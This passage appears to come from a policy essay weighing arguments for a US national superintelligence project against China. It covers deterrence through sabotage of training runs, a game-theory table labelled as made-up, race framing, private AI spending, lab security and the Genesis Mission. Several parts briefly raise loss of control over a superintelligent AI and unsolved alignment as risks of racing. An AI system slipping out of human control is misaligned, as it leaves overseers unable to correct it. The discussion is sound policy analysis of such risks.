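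The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report takes a darker view of China's aims, but it describes a contest for customers. It says China deliberately gives away open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, with support from state policy and capital, and has begun to make money from this. The committee compares the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. The right response to this strategy would be a competitive American open-weight model and better security checks, and reaching superintelligence first would do little to help.

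For now, the public evidence strongly supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI, but gives little support to the claim that its government is racing to superintelligence, which the fourth premise requires. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, and Beijing could change its policy quickly.

### Sabotage, trust and the chance of an agreement

The strongest critics of a national project accept that superintelligence could be decisive and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect China to sabotage any American project that could overpower it, first with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Each side would know this about the other, so neither would make an open bid for dominance, a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction".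 They still take competition with China seriously. Schmidt chaired the AI commission of 2018, and all three favour keeping chips out of rivals' hands and making more of them in the United States.

Deterrence of this kind works only if each side can see what the other is building, which becomes harder if dangerous advances need fewer chips. It also requires both sides to agree roughly on which projects justify an attack, and no such agreement exists.

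Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the assumptions behind a race also imply that it would be self-defeating, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and extreme concentration of power at home. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

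Some made-up numbers show what is at stake in that claim. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose the United States gets 4 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while China races. If racing alone is worth 5, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are worthless unless somebody enforces them. If racing alone is worth only 3, because even the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, the best choice depends on q, the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. Inspections could raise q by letting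 each side check how the other is using its chips.

Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends heavily on whether the winner could control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks control is solvable, but he also writes that things "could very easily go off the rails" during a rapid intelligence explosion. A commenter on Aaronson's post wrote that Aschenbrenner would be completely right if anyone knew how to align a superintelligent AI, but that since nobody does, a race with China is about the worst possible plan. Aaronson conceded that Aschenbrenner had "only pretty weak rebuttals" to this. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying the opposite about military AI, that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

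The historian Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that China has a reason to negotiate now. The Soviet Union was not ready to limit its strategic weapons until it had caught up with the United States. China is behind in AI, but Ferguson considers it rational for China to fear what the United States might do with its advantage. He points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, and expected China to go at least six months without an equivalent.

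Fear could also lead to war. Ferguson thinks China might try to take control of Taiwan's trade, and with it TSMC's chip factories, perhaps starting by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. His own Soviet example suggests that the weaker side usually prefers to catch up before it negotiates, and in June 2026 he saw little sign of an agreement on AI. Still, his argument shows that the sixth premise is a guess about diplomacy that the two governments have barely tested.

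### Who benefits from calling it a race?

In international relations, "securitisation" means that leaders persuade people that a problem threatens their survival and so justifies emergency measures. Nathan Sears (2023) examined ten dangers to humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. He found that the great powers tended to fail when they treated a danger as a matter of national security, and did better when they treated it as a threat to everyone. Critics of Aschenbrenner apply this finding to his essay, which presents China as the main enemy and so makes a joint pause look like surrender.

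Ten cases can't show that the framing caused the failures. States may use the language of national security precisely when a technology is too useful to give up. Still, race talk can make a race more likely. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which gives both better evidence that they are in a race. Arbel and Tokson worry that American policy is producing this cycle.

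Companies benefit more immediately from the idea of a race with China, because it gives them an argument against regulation. The head of a technology trade group called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says rules would help China win. Ferguson reports that the group raised more than $125 million in a year. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has argued since 2023 that the largest firms benefit most from talk of an arms race, because it makes limits on them seem to help a rival.

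This doesn't refute the race argument, since an interested party can still be right, but it does show how little the argument settles about policy. Aschenbrenner and Senator Ted Cruz both start from the importance of the contest with China. Aschenbrenner concludes that it shouldn't be left to companies, while Cruz concludes that companies shouldn't be burdened with rules. No fact about scaling favours either conclusion.

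### Can only a state pay?

One possible argument for a national project is that further scaling will become too expensive for companies. Scaling laws give this argument some support, since each further cut in loss takes much more compute. But Aschenbrenner never relied much on cost. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that each of the big technology companies would be willing to invest "many hundreds of billions (at least)".

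That prediction looks correct. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg's count. That is more than 80 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Annual spending is a fairer measure, and it is also very large. In early 2026, Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google to spend more than $400 billion that year, according to Luong. By October, the four companies' plans, as reported by Fortune, totaled as much as $740 billion.

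The claim that only a state can pay for larger models is false at present, but it could become true if investors lose confidence. Ferguson considers a case in which four of the largest companies spend $9 trillion over five years. To earn a 10% return, they would need $900 billion a year in profit after paying for energy and replacing worn-out equipment, which he says would require about $2.7 trillion in revenue. He calls that ambitious, to say the least. The Next Web reported that the building boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. If revenue fell well short, private investors would stop funding larger models, and a government that still wanted them for strategic reasons might have to pay for them itself.

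Public money makes more difference in China, where companies spend less. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half.

### Security and control

The arguments from security and control don't depend on who pays, because even a laboratory with unlimited private money can have spies on its staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States, and concludes that the status quo can't continue. If the laboratories have been penetrated, a race makes little sense until they are secure, because China may soon obtain every American advance.

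How much a thief gains from stealing research secrets depends partly on the share of progress that comes from better methods. If methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, stealing a year's worth of them is as useful as having ten times the chips. At the rate Patel and Han measured, it would be as useful as having only 57% more chips. The case for guarding research secrets is therefore strongest if compute matters less than the race argument usually assumes. Stolen weights are valuable in either case, since the thief gets the finished model.

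It is less clear that good security requires a national project. The government could set binding security standards, vet key staff and share intelligence with the companies while leaving them independent. Aschenbrenner thinks this would not be enough against China's best spies, and he may be right. But state control doesn't guarantee security either. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

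Concerns about control are also reasons both for and against a national project. Anyone who fears that a chief executive could use superintelligence to seize power has reason to want public oversight. Putting all the leading researchers and most of the chips under one authority would remove that danger, but it would give the president a capability that no other part of government could match. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution to prevent abuse and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. He also notes that Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Ordinary oversight would be difficult if a superintelligence project were equally secret.

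### The Genesis Mission

The United States has a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order describes it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform that links the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large collections of scientific data. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The mission's subjects include nuclear energy, new materials and biotechnology.

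The mission is a programme for using AI in research. The order doesn't make AGI or superintelligence a goal, merge the AI companies or give the government control of their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed agreements to take part, but they still build and fund their own frontier models. An executive order can't appropriate funds, so the mission's size depends on what Congress gives the Department of Energy. The mission's security rules cover the data and models on its own platform, but not the weights that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect, which remain on the companies' servers.
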